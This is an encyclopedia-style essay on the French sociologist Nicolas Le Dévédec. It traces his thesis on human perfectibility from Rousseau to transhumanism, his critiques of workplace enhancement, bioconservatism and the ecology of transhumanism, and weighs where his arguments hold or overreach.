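# Nicolas Le Dévédec, sociologist of human perfectibility and critic of transhumanism

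## Education, the doctoral thesis and the first book, to 2015

Nicolas Le Dévédec is a French sociologist and political scientist, and an associate professor in the Department of Management at HEC Montréal, the city's French-language business school. He studies what eighteenth-century writers meant by improving human beings, how that meaning has changed, and why so many people now look to drugs, implants and genes for improvement. He is best known as a critic of transhumanism, with books in French in 2015, 2021 and 2024. In *improving human beings to make them perform* (2025), an article for general readers in Stuff, he wrote that the movement's central risk is that it "can depoliticize our imaginations".

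Perfectibility, a central idea of eighteenth-century thought, is the human capacity to change and improve. Jean-Jacques Rousseau coined the French word in 1755. Transhumanism is the movement that wants to use technology to radically increase human physical, mental and emotional capacities, and eventually to overcome ageing and death. *Cosmos-politanism*, a study of the movement's visions of world order, describes this goal by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "post-human" beings with "vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". The organised movement is small. In *Le meilleur des mondes transhumanistes*, Le Dévédec (2014) put the membership of its world association, which had renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, at nearly 6,000. He still thought the movement worth taking seriously, partly because a culture of performance favoured its growth and partly because people were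 already doing much of what it recommended.

Human enhancement, in French often *l'humain augmenté*, is the use of drugs, devices or genetic techniques to raise performance rather than to treat illness. In *L'humain augmenté, un enjeu social*, Le Dévédec and Guis (2013) define it as the technical "improvement" (their quotation marks) of physical, intellectual and emotional performance. An athlete who dopes and a student who takes a stimulant before an exam both practise enhancement, whether or not they have heard of transhumanism.

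Depoliticisation, a concept central to most of Le Dévédec's criticism, means treating a problem as a technical or biological fact to which people must adapt, when society could decide what to do about it. If students cannot keep up with their course load, for example, they can take stimulants or the university can change the load. The problem has been depoliticised when nobody thinks of changing the load any more. He therefore criticises debates that stop at safety, consent and fair access, and his objection would apply even to a harmless pill that was free and available to everyone. Genethique's *transhumanism refutes the possibility of an authentically human life* quotes him as objecting that an approach which minimises the risks and maximises the advantages "largely overlooks the basic questions". In *La grande adaptation*, Le Dévédec (2019) argues that transhumanism involves a relation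 to the world, to the community and to the *polis*, which ethical and utilitarian debate tends to leave unexamined.

### Rennes and Montréal

Le Dévédec trained in Rennes, in Brittany. HEC Montréal's profile, *Nicolas Le Dévédec*, lists a *maîtrise* in sociology (the old French fourth-year degree) from Université de Rennes II and a master's in political science from Université de Rennes I. He continued in both subjects for his doctorate through a *cotutelle*, in which a student enrols at two universities, usually in different countries, has a supervisor at each, and receives a degree from both for a single thesis. His doctorate counted as sociology in Montréal and as political science in Rennes.

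The political scientist Jean Baudouin supervised him in Rennes, and Céline Lafontaine, a sociologist of science and technology, supervised him in Montréal. Lafontaine had already published two books close to his subject. *L'empire cybernétique* (2004) traced the influence of cybernetics, the post-war science of control and communication in machines and living things, on French structuralism and postmodern thought, and through them on ideas of the posthuman. *La société postmortelle* (2008) argued that biomedicine had come to treat death as a technical problem, something to postpone without limit, and examined what this does to the bonds between people. Le Dévédec's thesis has parallels with both books. It discusses postmodern thinkers just before the transhumanists and uses anti-ageing medicine as one of its opening examples. It is hard to judge from outside how much of this came from her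 supervision and how much from a shared interest.

Rennes I planned to accept Le Dévédec's thesis, *La société de l'amélioration* (2013), on 4 December 2013. Its librarians entered that date when they catalogued the thesis on 13 November, so the record does not confirm that the acceptance took place that day. He had the degree by the end of 2014, when the Montréal magazine *Relations* introduced him as a doctor of both subjects who was lecturing in sociology at Université de Montréal.

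### From Rousseau to the transhumanists

The thesis title means roughly "the society of improvement", and its subtitle refers to a reversal (*renversement*) of human perfectibility between Enlightenment humanism and the enhanced human. Le Dévédec starts from present practices such as doping in sport, psychoactive drugs that sharpen the intellect or steady the emotions, reproductive technologies, and medicine meant to erase signs of ageing. He contrasts a humanist model, in which people improve the human condition in and through society, a hope central to the democratic ideal, with a contemporary model, in which they use technology to adapt the human being and transform life itself. He asks how Western thought moved from the first model to the second.

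Le Dévédec answers with a genealogy, a history that explains a present idea by the steps that led to it. Promoters of enhancement often present it as inevitable, and he uses this method to try to remove what he calls the mask of ineluctability. If the present model has a history, people at some point came to prefer it to another, and others can reconsider that preference.

In the French abstract he presents the history in pairs: Rousseau to Marx, Auguste Comte to Francis Galton, and the postmodern thinkers to the transhumanists. The order makes more sense as an argument than as a chronology, since Comte was twenty years older than Marx. On this reading, Marx is on Rousseau's side of the divide and Comte begins the line of thought that leads to Galton.

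Rousseau introduced perfectibility in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) to distinguish humans from animals. He wrote that an animal is after a few months what it will be all its life, and that its species is after a thousand years what it was in the first. Humans go on changing, as individuals and as a species. The introduction to *Humanism and its Discontents. The Rise of Transhumanism and Posthumanism* translates his phrase as "the ability to perfect oneself" and credits him as the first to point to this open horizon. Rousseau thought society needed repair, through politics and education. In *The Social Contract*, citizens make their own laws, and *Emile* proposes a different upbringing.

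For Marx, society is still what must be improved, and revolution is the means. He held that human nature is bound up with social relations, above all those of production, so changing people requires first changing who owns the land and the factories. But he also counted on the growth of industry to make a free society possible, so control over nature is far more central to his hopes than to Rousseau's.

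Comte, who gave sociology its name, also wanted to reorganise society, but he differed over who should do it. He observed that nobody claims freedom of conscience in astronomy, and he expected the same deference in politics once it had become a science. Experts would find the laws of social development and everyone else would accept them. Lalevee (2022), in a history of early French social science, gives some independent support for a break at this point, because the chapter on Comte and his teacher Saint-Simon is headed "After perfectibility".

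Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of a population's inherited qualities by influencing who has children. The aim was now to improve the organism instead of society, through breeding instead of legislation and schooling.

The postmodern thinkers of the late twentieth century are harder to fit into this history, because most of them did not propose to improve anything. Jean-François Lyotard defined the postmodern in 1979 as incredulity towards grand narratives, including the story of human emancipation. Michel Foucault had ended a 1966 book by suggesting that "man", as an object of knowledge, might soon disappear. Such ideas presumably matter here because the technical remaking of individuals meets less resistance where few people believe in a common political project and there is no settled definition of the human being to defend. This is the weakest step in the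 sequence. Donna Haraway's cyborg manifesto of 1985 welcomed the mixing of human and machine for openly socialist and feminist ends, which makes it hard to call depoliticised.

Transhumanists seek to improve the individual body and mind. In the *Relations* article, Le Dévédec lists their means, including drugs, nanotechnology, freezing the dead, merging humans with machines, and a "liberal" eugenics chosen by parents rather than imposed by the state.

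Two things change between Rousseau and the transhumanists. The means of improvement shift first, with Comte, from the decisions of citizens to the knowledge of experts, and later, with Galton, the thing to be improved becomes the organism rather than society. If the "reversal" has a date, it is the second half of the nineteenth century, and other historians support Le Dévédec well on this point. A reviewer of Alexandre Moatti's book on the French roots of transhumanism between 1930 and 1980, writing in La Vie des idées (2021), names eugenics and cybernetics among the sources that Max More, the movement's founder, passed over when he claimed to be continuing the Enlightenment.

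Le Dévédec describes eugenics as depoliticisation because eugenicists treated poverty and crime as hereditary, not as problems that a society could address by changing its own arrangements. Governments can depoliticise problems in this sense through ordinary politics, as when legislatures in several countries passed sterilisation laws in the name of eugenics.

### Was there a reversal?

Many people in the eighteenth century already wanted to improve the human body. Condorcet, in the *Sketch* he wrote in hiding in 1793 and 1794, expected greater equality between and within nations, and expected medicine to lengthen human life with no limit that anyone could assign. Thomas Malthus spent a chapter of his 1798 *Essay on the Principle of Population* attacking this idea, which he called the organic perfectibility of man. A few years later, the physician Pierre Cabanis thought it shameful that people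 worked so hard to breed better animals and plants but neglected their own race. *From Perfectibility to Perversion*, a study of ideas of improvement in France in the second half of the eighteenth century, draws on Rousseau, the naturalist Buffon, and medical theorists from before and after the Revolution.

In the *Relations* article, Le Dévédec grants that the wish to perfect nature, including human nature, by technical means was already part of the modern project, from Francis Bacon to Condorcet and Cabanis. But he argues that the humanist quest was never limited to this. For the thinkers he has in mind, perfectibility was inseparable from social justice and political liberty, with education and democracy as its pillars.

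The reply is fair to Condorcet, who did want both social and biological improvement, but it changes the thesis. If the Enlightenment had both hopes and the transhumanists kept only the biological one, then the social hope was lost rather than reversed. Le Dévédec's best phrase from 2014, the "forgetting of society", fits this reading better than "reversal" does. He took it from the title of a book by the Quebec sociologist Michel Freitag.

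Rousseau raises a separate difficulty, because he did not think perfectibility was good for people. In the passage that introduces it, he calls it the source of all human misfortunes. He says it draws people out of a tranquil original condition, produces their errors along with their knowledge and their vices along with their virtues, and eventually makes them tyrants over themselves and over nature. He adds that only humans can grow senile, since only they have acquired something to lose. *Perfectibilities* (2024) reports that the French philosopher Bertrand Binoche describes this as a perfectibility without perfection.

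If perfectibility is only a capacity to change, for better or worse, it has no direction to reverse. The optimistic view of perfectibility as progress came from Rousseau's successors, notably Condorcet, who also looked forward to ever longer lives. Le Dévédec needs a starting point that is hopeful about improvement and seeks it mainly in society. Rousseau looks to society but offers little of that hope, and Condorcet's hope extends to biology.

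The argument is stronger if it takes its diagnosis from Rousseau and its optimism from someone else. The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer argued in 1932 that Rousseau's great innovation was to blame evil on society rather than on God or individual human nature. If society made people wretched, the remedy should be sought in society, and a drug that helps someone bear a bad social arrangement leaves that arrangement unchanged. This is very close to what Le Dévédec means by depoliticisation, and it doesn't depend on the eighteenth century having been hopeful. However, Rousseau can then no longer represent the Enlightenment as a whole. He becomes one of its critics, and his warning about human tyranny over nature might be more useful to a critic of transhumanism than any ideal of progress.

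Other scholars disagree on whether there was a break. *Perfectibilities* draws a "direct line" to modern humanism and its projected transcendence by transhumanism, although it also discusses the question of what has been lost since Rousseau. The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon sees a rupture, but locates it elsewhere than Le Dévédec does. Enlightenment thinkers promised to develop, gradually and through the course of history, a potential that they assumed humans already had. Transhumanists want to go beyond what is humanly possible, through a change that would not be another stage in that development. Simon's test has an advantage over the contrast between society and organism because it can separate even Condorcet from the transhumanists, since Condorcet's long-lived people would still be the outcome of slow historical progress. But it offers no political lesson, which is what Le Dévédec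 was seeking.

### The book of 2015

Liber, a Montréal publisher of philosophy and social science, published the work in 2015 as *La société de l'amélioration. La perfectibilité humaine des Lumières au transhumanisme*. The author's note to Le Dévédec (2017), in *Corps augmentés, êtres exploités*, identifies him as the book's author. The book keeps the thesis's main title, but its subtitle drops the word *renversement* and ends with transhumanism, a movement with leaders and manifestos, instead of the figure of *l'humain augmenté*. Le Dévédec has since referred readers to the book for a fuller account of transhumanism and its doctrines.

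He kept the claim of a reversal after giving up the word. Genethique quotes him as saying that the transhumanist project turns the Enlightenment idea of mankind "upside down", because the Enlightenment wanted to "change the world" by political means and transhumanists want to "change human beings" by technical ones. A 2018 article repeats the claim for English-speaking sociologists. *Cosmos-politanism* cites that article in support of the opposite emphasis, describing transhumanism as "a new version of an old dream" that had already occupied Condorcet, Diderot and William Godwin.

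The *Relations* article, published between the thesis and the book, goes further than either subtitle by calling, in its last lines, for a humanism rooted in the fragility of life and a way of thinking about human beings that does not start from the modern idea of tearing oneself away from nature. Enlightenment thinkers held that idea as much as transhumanists do, and Le Dévédec later revised his view of modernity accordingly.

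## The post at HEC Montréal, and the articles on work and on bioconservatism

Le Dévédec had joined HEC Montréal by December 2016, when the proofs of an article listed the school as his address. In autumn 2017 *Relations* introduced him as an assistant professor (*professeur adjoint*) in the Department of Management, and he still held that title in April 2021, according to the foreword to a master's thesis. By 2026 he was an associate professor, according to HEC Montréal's *Faculty list of Department of Management*.

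A management department is an unusual place for a critic of the culture of performance, but at least one of his courses suits him. In winter 2024 he taught GEST 60401, *Regards croisés sur l'entreprise*, to master's students in management. An economist and a management scholar together teach the English version, *Comparative Perspectives on Societal Issues and Business Organisations*, in which students discuss fundamental texts in economics, sociology, anthropology and history. They start with the emergence of modern Western society and its social and environmental consequences, then turn to the business firm. In its French description, HEC Montréal adds that students should learn to step back from management techniques, and recommends taking the course near the end of the degree. His other recent course is MNGT 40410, which he taught every autumn and winter from winter 2024 to winter 2026.

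His HEC Montréal profile also lists three master's theses that he supervised with colleagues. Aurélien Clavier wrote about big data and democracy in Barcelona's digital governance (2020, with Marlei Pozzebon), Jean-François Biron about "smart drugs" in Quebec business schools (2021, with Joé T. Martineau), and Bénédicte Sagnières about leadership skills in the presence of artificial intelligence (2022, with Melanie Robinson).

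Biron's subject is the closest to Le Dévédec's, and he came to it through AI. Biron (2021) recounts in *L'augmentation cognitive à des fins de performance* that he had been reading forecasts that automation might threaten nearly half of Canadian jobs within ten to twenty years. He then came across Ray Kurzweil, the Google engineer who thinks that people can rival AI only by merging with machines. He asked Le Dévédec which technology people usually mean when they talk about enhanced humans in organisations, and the answer was smart drugs.

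### Workers for markets that never close

Le Dévédec barely touched on work in his 2014 article for *Relations*, but his 2017 article for the magazine explains why enhanced people might be useful to an economy. He begins with the essayist Jonathan Crary, whose book *24/7* describes markets and infrastructure that allow people to work and consume without a break. Crary argues that these have existed for some time, and that the newer ambition is to make human beings match them. Sleep is the obvious obstacle. Military researchers are looking for ways to keep soldiers going without it, and Crary suspects the sleepless soldier is a forerunner of the sleepless worker or consumer.

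Le Dévédec looks for signs of this in civilian workplaces. He cites a 2012 report from Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences on enhancement and the future of work, which covers drugs, robotics, implanted chips and cosmetic surgery. The report discusses gains in productivity and the prospect of people working in more extreme conditions or later in life. It also suggests that cognitive enhancers or brain stimulation might interest employees who find parts of their job unstimulating. This is probably the article's best example of depoliticisation, although he doesn't label it as one, because the report considers treating the employee who finds a job dull when the employer could redesign the job.

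His next example is egg freezing, which Facebook, Google and Apple offered to pay for so that female employees could postpone motherhood without interrupting their careers. Le Dévédec quotes Anne Weisberg of the Families and Work Institute, who expected staff in companies with an all-work-all-the-time culture to take the benefit as a sign of what the company wanted from them. His argument needs this point because it explains how employees can come under pressure without being forced. Once an employer offers a way round a limit, keeping to the limit becomes a personal choice, and people who make that choice can look less committed. Karen Dale and Brian Bloomfield, researchers at Lancaster University, argue that enhancement makes extreme work seem normal in this way.

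The article's third example fits less well. The Swedish company Epicenter and the Belgian company New Fusion offered employees a microchip under the skin that opens doors and operates the photocopier. A chip that replaces a badge doesn't make anyone faster or less tired. It raises a different worry, about how far a company's equipment should extend into its employees' bodies.

The drugs are the most important case, because people already use them to work more. Le Dévédec writes that non-medical use of stimulants is common among students and in some occupations, naming finance, aviation and health. *Pharmaceutical cognitive doping in students* (2018), a review of the research, gives rates from 1.3% to 33%, depending on the country and the definition of doping, so whether "common" is right depends heavily on what one counts.

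He also claims that people take these drugs to keep up with work rather than to escape from it. Biron's thesis offers some evidence for this. Biron conducted semi-structured interviews with nine healthy students in Quebec business schools and management faculties who had all used prescription stimulants to improve their cognitive performance. He compared them with Marcelo Otero and Johanne Collin's ideal type of the "Insider", roughly someone who uses drugs to succeed by society's norms rather than to reject them. He concludes that his participants fit the type and set themselves apart from compulsive users. He also examined how they eased the moral dilemma, for example by seeing the drug as a tool, distinguishing it from street drugs and regulating their own consumption.

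The interviews support Le Dévédec's view of students' motives, but they can't show that pressure leads students to take drugs. Biron would have needed to interview classmates who felt the same pressure and took nothing. Students who agree to discuss their drug use with a researcher may also be more in control of it than most users. Le Dévédec helped to supervise the thesis, so it isn't an independent test of his view.

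Some people in management share part of his diagnosis. The Ordre des CRHA, the professional body for human-resources advisers in Quebec, has published a warning that employers who ban substances will only make the problem worse if they send contradictory messages and the pace of work keeps increasing. It recommends kindness and coherence, both as a remedy and as the best way to encourage healthy performance. Le Dévédec, by contrast, calls for a different kind of society. He thinks regulating capitalism is futile, because a system built on endless growth has to deny the limits of nature, and therefore of human beings. He invokes the early socialists Robert Owen, Charles Fourier and Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who hoped that people would work less, more freely and with more satisfaction.

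His dismissal of regulation goes too far. Owen himself campaigned for laws to limit working hours in cotton mills, and legislatures later shortened the working day in countries that stayed capitalist. Such laws are the kind of remedy that follows from Le Dévédec's idea of depoliticisation, since they changed the work rather than the worker's body. He could reply that phones and global markets have since eroded these limits, and that an eight-hour day means little to someone who answers messages at midnight, but that would show that regulation is difficult, not that it is futile.

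Guillaume Fauvel later made a related argument in *Le transhumanisme au service de l’idéologie du travail* (2024), published in the Quebec political science journal *Politique et Sociétés*. Le Dévédec attributes the pressure mainly to companies and markets, whereas Fauvel gives a larger role to how people see themselves. He argues that work now depends on the ability to learn, innovate and adapt, so people come to treat their whole selves as human capital, an asset they must keep improving. They experience this as normal, or even as a way of giving value to their lives, so they don't rebel. Fauvel takes the phrase "ideology of work" from Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology whom Le Dévédec also cites.

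Fauvel also argues that enhancement yields a double surplus value. In Marx's theory, an employer pays for a worker's capacity to work and keeps whatever the work produces beyond that cost. Fauvel sees a second profit in everything that workers do to make themselves more efficient. A worker who spends part of her wages on a stimulant, for instance, gives the manufacturer a profit and returns to her employer more productive. In *Les acteurs du transhumanisme*, Le Dévédec (2017) describes the sellers in such a market, which he calls an economy of hope. His examples include Calico, which Google founded in 2013 to study ageing, and Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016 to connect brains with AI. But Calico's research concerns longer life rather than harder work, so it is weak evidence of what employers want.

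Le Dévédec writes more concretely about workplaces, while Fauvel better explains why people would enhance themselves willingly. Fauvel is also more open to technology. He thinks it could serve other ends under a different political direction, whereas Le Dévédec stresses that it cannot free anyone by itself.

### The critique of bioconservatism

Le Dévédec's criticism of transhumanism has also attracted readers who object to enhancement for quite different reasons. Genethique, a site set up by the Fondation Jérôme Lejeune, reported approvingly on an article he published in Le Figaro on 2 September 2016. The French foundation opposes abortion and research on embryos. The site's editors quoted his warnings about a new liberal eugenics, growing intolerance of disability and the treatment of old age as a disease. By then he had been working for more than a year on a critique of American thinkers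 with similar concerns.

Earlier in 2016, Le Dévédec (2016) had set out the underlying problem in *L’homme augmenté, la biomédecine et la nécessité de (re)penser la vie*: enhancement medicine unsettles the borders between the human being, society and the living world, so we need to rethink life. Bioconservatives already respond to this problem by opposing enhancement, because they hold that life itself is sacred or that nobody should alter human nature.

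In *Entre la sacralisation de la vie et l’essentialisation de la nature humaine*, Le Dévédec (2017) examines two bioconservatives, the bioethicist Leon Kass and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Bioconservatives have no organisation comparable to Humanity+, but many of them met on the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001 and Barack Obama dissolved in 2009. Kass chaired it until 2005, and Fukuyama was a member until 2004.

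Kass worked in molecular biology at the US National Institutes of Health, then turned to ethics after Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* convinced him that the technical mastery of nature could dehumanise people. His main argument concerns dignity. He holds that the body is something we are as well as something we have, so anyone who treats it as raw material treats a person as a mere means, which Kant forbade. Le Dévédec agrees with Kass this far, and considers the argument a useful guide to a "biocapitalism" that turns the body into a commodity, the subject of a 2014 book by his former supervisor, Lafontaine.

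Kass thinks that nature is an indispensable but insufficient moral guide, and that bioethics also needs a religious view of human beings. Le Dévédec calls this the sacralisation of life and objects to its political consequences. Like opponents of abortion, Kass gives the embryo an intrinsic dignity. He also connects the transhumanists' claim to do as they like with their bodies to the slogan that every child should be a wanted child, since he thinks the slogan leads parents to see children as a means of satisfying their own desires. In a 1997 essay on courtship, he suggested that stigmatising infidelity and promiscuity again might help. Le Dévédec replies that Kass treats women's control over their own bodies as a first step towards the posthuman, and that he abandons secular politics. He cites the philosopher Corine Pelluchon, who accepts that religious teaching can inform public debate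 but denies that it can be the foundation of democratic politics.

Fukuyama's objection is more directly political. In 1992 he argued that history, understood as a contest between forms of government, might have ended with the victory of liberal democracy. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he explains the victory by human nature. People have deep-rooted instincts, regimes that fight these instincts eventually fail, and liberal democracy fits them best. A technology powerful enough to change human nature could therefore also undermine liberal democracy. In 2004 he chose transhumanism as the world's most dangerous idea for a special issue of *Foreign Policy*.

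Here too Le Dévédec accepts the starting point, that politics has something to do with our being living creatures. Hannah Arendt traced the capacity for political action to birth, because every newcomer can begin something new. Jürgen Habermas argued that genetic manipulation could upset the symmetry between generations on which democratic equality depends. Neither relied on a fixed human essence, and Le Dévédec's second charge is that Fukuyama does. Fukuyama wants philosophers to return to the tradition before Kant, which grounded right and morality in nature. He blames the break with that tradition partly on Rousseau's idea of perfectibility, which Le Dévédec had spent his doctorate defending. Le Dévédec answers with the Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who defined democracy as a society's ability to question its own institutions. If liberal market democracy already follows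 from human nature, a society has little left to question.

Le Dévédec groups Fukuyama with the transhumanists because he sees a "biologisation" of the debate in both. The transhumanists would alter the body to suit existing society, while Fukuyama infers the right society from the body as it is. Either view leaves citizens no real decision about how to live together. The charge fits Kass less well, because he openly denies that nature can settle moral questions. On Le Dévédec's own evidence, Kass's fault is that he settles them by religious authority.

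Kass and Fukuyama could reply that they are the ones asking society to decide. Kass's council recommended a ban on cloning to produce children, and Fukuyama ends his book by arguing that governments should regulate biotechnology. They could also ask why Le Dévédec would object to a harmless, freely available pill, since it is hard to say what the pill would damage if human beings have no nature and are simply open to change. Transhumanists also appeal to this openness to change, and the article quotes Bostrom's statement that their movement began by challenging the premise that human nature is, and should remain, essentially unalterable. Kass's view is also less rigid than the charge suggests. He says that dignity evolves and "is not carved in stone", but that without certain characteristics we would become something other than what we are.

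Le Dévédec has part of an answer. He says that an indeterminate being is not a disembodied one, and he can borrow from Habermas an objection based on equality, which doesn't assume a human essence. That objection applies to genes that parents choose for their children, and his own argument about work applies to drugs that adults take under competitive pressure. Neither applies to an adult who takes a safe drug under no pressure. To object in that case, he would need to say what a good human life involves, as Kass at least tries to do.

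Le Dévédec also adopts a criticism from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, who noticed that Fukuyama treats human nature as changeable when he warns about biotechnology and as a necessary essence when he defends liberal democracy. This inconsistency damages the idea that history has ended, but it does much less damage to the warning. A form of government may suit human nature as it happens to be, and that alone would be a reason for caution about changing it.

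Le Dévédec ends the article by asking for a secular and progressive politics of life that takes account of what Pelluchon calls *vivre de* ("living from"), meaning all the conditions that nourish human beings. He leaves this as a challenge for the social sciences. The bioconservatives came close to it in one respect, because both Kass and Fukuyama compare the respect they want for human nature with the respect that environmentalists want for the rest of nature. Le Dévédec uses Fukuyama's comparison as his epigraph and praises Kass's.

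## The ecological critique of 2021 and 2022

In his second book, *Le mythe de l'humain augmenté* (2021), Le Dévédec tried to supply the secular politics of life he had called for in 2017. Écosociété, a Montréal publisher of political and ecological books, brought it out. Parts of the book extend his argument about work, and the last chapter turns to the ecological crisis. He reworked one of the book's chapters in *« Sans limites »* (Le Dévédec, 2021), an article for the Quebec journal *Cahiers Société*. In 2022 he also wrote on the subject for *Terrestres*, a French review of political ecology.

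Ravet (2021), in *Livres*, the book pages of *Relations*, explains that the book's title uses "myth" in Roland Barthes's sense, meaning the part of a dominant ideology that makes it seem natural. He adds that Le Dévédec draws on Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who wanted to re-educate the population to suit the new demands of capitalist production. Ravet finds the book convincing, though sometimes repetitive and "incantatory". *Relations* had published Le Dévédec twice, so even this mild complaint carries some weight.

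A second favourable review, Dupont's *Nicolas Le Dévédec, Le mythe de l'humain augmenté* (2022), compares enhancement with the assembly line. Dupont points out that factory owners also controlled workers' bodies, but only while the workers were in the factory. The comparison helps the book's argument about work, because a drug or an implant stays in the employee's body after they leave work.

### Autonomy, mastery and deliverance

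Le Dévédec bases his ecological argument on a distinction from Castoriadis, whose definition of democracy he had already used against Fukuyama. Castoriadis held that two "imaginaries" conflict in modern societies. An imaginary is, roughly, the set of shared meanings by which a society understands itself and decides what is worth wanting. The imaginary of autonomy is people's desire to make their own rules, individually and together, and it is the source of the democratic ideal. The imaginary of mastery is a drive for unlimited control of nature, and Le Dévédec ties it closely to capitalism and endless growth.

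The French philosopher Aurélien Berlan applied this distinction to freedom. Some people understand freedom as deliverance (*délivrance*) from the limits that nature and communal life impose. Others understand it as autonomy, and want to run their own activities rather than hand them to institutions that end up imposing their own demands. A supermarket, for example, can free someone who dislikes digging from having to grow food, but that person then depends on its prices and suppliers. The members of a shared garden still have to dig, but they decide together what to grow.

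Le Dévédec thinks that transhumanists understand freedom only as deliverance from whatever ties people to the living world, including the body, its fragility and its death. One of his examples is Marc Roux, president of the French transhumanist association Technoprog, who proposes "amortality", a life largely free of disease and ageing that could last several centuries.

The distinction also changes what Le Dévédec says about the Enlightenment. The American transhumanist James Hughes claims that the movement descends from part of Enlightenment philosophy, and Bostrom traces it to rational humanism. Le Dévédec now grants that such thinkers are in a sense entitled to claim this ancestry, although he still calls the comparison debatable. In 2014 he had played down the technical ambition of Bacon, Condorcet and Cabanis. He now presents it as one of the constitutive dimensions of modernity, on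 a par with political autonomy.

This account is better history than the one in the thesis, because Condorcet can belong to both strands. But it weakens the charge that transhumanists turned the Enlightenment upside down, and Le Dévédec has to argue instead that they kept the wrong strand of it.

Le Dévédec's main example of transhumanist confidence in continued growth is Max More, who named his philosophy extropianism in opposition to entropy, the measure of disorder that never decreases in an isolated system. In his statement of extropian principles, More foresees no shortage of the resources needed for growth and considers growth compatible with environmental quality. He also expects migration into space to greatly increase the available energy. An earlier pioneer, Fereidoun Esfandiary, wrote in 1989 of "a limitless universe of limitless resources". Le Dévédec contrasts them with political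 ecologists, who start from the claim that infinite growth in a finite world is impossible.

He goes too far when he says that the movement began by denying the law of entropy. Plants build up order locally while creating more disorder elsewhere, so a person can want more order without rejecting physics. The real weakness is More's forecast about resources, which other transhumanists have dropped. In *Malédiction des objets absents*, a doctoral thesis on the movement, the philosopher Gabriel Dorthe (2019) quotes a Humanity+ statement that current technologies are unsustainable and that essential resources could run out this century. Humanity+ still refuses to accept the limit as permanent, since it calls space colonisation the only truly long-term solution.

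### Why he calls the escape from limits an illusion

Le Dévédec objects that the deliverance transhumanism promises fails by its own standards, because it leaves people with less autonomy and less control over nature. He still thinks bioconservatives are mistaken to object that enhancement would corrupt human nature.

Le Dévédec argues that overcoming a natural limit by technical means only transfers it to a large technical system, which people come to depend on but have little political control over. He quotes Lafontaine, his former supervisor, who wrote that individuals today owe their relative independence to a vast technoscientific apparatus that tends to erase their political autonomy. He also borrows the geographer David Harvey's idea of "accumulation by dispossession". Companies profit when people can no longer meet their own needs and have to rely on the market.

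This gives Le Dévédec a possible objection to the harmless, freely available pill that was a problem for his earlier arguments. A person who needed the pill to concentrate would depend on whoever made it. But diabetics depend on insulin manufacturers too, and few people would call them freer without insulin. The Covid-19 pandemic is another hard case. Dupont sees disconcerting similarities between the world Le Dévédec describes and the health measures of the time, but the vaccines that made people rely on a few manufacturers also helped them resume a common life.

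Le Dévédec therefore needs a way to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable dependence on technology. He could draw on one of his footnotes, which recalls that for Castoriadis autonomy includes the ability to limit oneself. By that test, dependence is acceptable if citizens chose to rely on the technology and could change their minds. Insulin could pass, but so could some forms of enhancement if a democracy chose them, which is roughly what left-wing transhumanists want.

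The argument about control over nature also starts from Castoriadis, who called modern mastery a "pseudo-mastery". The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa writes that the world people have tried to make available comes back to them as a monster. Le Dévédec gives climate change and the coronavirus pandemic as examples. He places both in the Anthropocene, the proposed name for the age in which humans alter the Earth on a geological scale. He argues that transhumanist principles lead to the worst possible reading of the Anthropocene, in which people treat the human power to unbalance the planet as a reason to seek still more power. He blames capitalism for the damage rather than humanity as a whole, as do the scholars who prefer the name Capitalocene.

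Climate change supports his argument well, since fossil fuels gave people enormous power but also had effects that they struggle to control. But he overstates his case when he calls today's climatic "and even pandemic" events the pure product of a capitalist way of inhabiting the world. Plague killed a large share of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. The wish for mastery, which Le Dévédec considers the deeper problem, can also survive the abolition of capitalism. Soviet planners diverted so much river water to cotton fields that most of the Aral Sea dried up.

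He then extends the argument from the planet to the body. Rosa uses the term "pathologies of acceleration" for cases where the economy moves faster than bodies and ecosystems can bear. Le Dévédec proposes "pathologies of augmentation" for the physical and mental exhaustion of people who constantly try to optimise themselves, and names burnout as one of the most glaring examples. He draws the link to ecology from the philosopher Barbara Stiegler, who describes this exhaustion as an intimate double of the exhaustion of the planet's resources.

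Burnout is weak evidence for this, because it affects many people who have never taken a stimulant or worn an implant. It counts against overwork more than against enhancement, and Le Dévédec offers no figures to show that people who use enhancers burn out more often. A transhumanist could also reply that fatigue is the sort of limit that enhancement should raise. Le Dévédec answers that living beings have finite resources and will eventually reach a limit. That is true, but it doesn't establish where the limit is or whether a drug can raise it. The comparison with the planet is also loose, since a tired person can recover with rest, unlike an exhausted mine.

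### A political ecology of life

Le Dévédec's remedy begins with political autonomy. He wants citizens to take back collective control of how they live and at what pace, and to loosen the hold of technoscience on their lives. He doesn't reject all technology, and mentions "low-tech" tools as an alternative. These ideas are mostly consistent with his earlier work, but he now finds even the modern ideal of autonomy too centred on humans, because it rests on the idea of tearing oneself away from nature, which he had already rejected in 2014. He therefore can't simply set modernity's ideal of autonomy against its technoscience.

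Le Dévédec proposes to give autonomy a new basis in life, and calls the result a "political ecology of life and living things". He draws on thinkers who find a kind of freedom in nature. The French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem thought that the human capacity to set norms must already exist in rudimentary form in living things. Murray Bookchin, an American theorist of social ecology, rejected the picture of nature as a hostile realm of necessity. If they are right, people don't have to escape nature to be free.

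Le Dévédec adds that humans are living beings too, and depend on their bodies, on one another and on their surroundings. He asks for a "declaration of interdependence" to replace the modern declaration of independence from nature. He borrows the ecofeminist call to "reclaim" nature, and returns to Pelluchon's idea of the conditions that nourish human beings. He would favour a politics of care, mutual aid and prudence, within the limits of a finite world.

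Le Dévédec moves too quickly from life to politics. An organism that regulates its temperature sets norms in Canguilhem's sense, but it doesn't question institutions, which was Castoriadis's test of democracy. The freedom that Le Dévédec finds in living things is therefore not yet the autonomy he wants to defend. He also comes close to drawing political conclusions from biology, as he had criticised Fukuyama for doing. He could reply that Fukuyama inferred a particular regime, whereas he infers only that people must take account of their bodies and surroundings. That reply is fair, but it leaves the content of his politics very open. Ravet similarly thinks that Le Dévédec argues for his political ecology too briefly, and would have liked to read more about collective action.

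Le Dévédec has reservations about posthumanism, a group of philosophies distinct from transhumanism despite the similar name. Posthumanists such as Rosi Braidotti and Cary Wolfe want to overcome human-centred thinking, and some philosophers in these circles would abolish the distinction between nature and culture. Le Dévédec wants to keep the distinction but complicate it by treating each side as helping to constitute the other.

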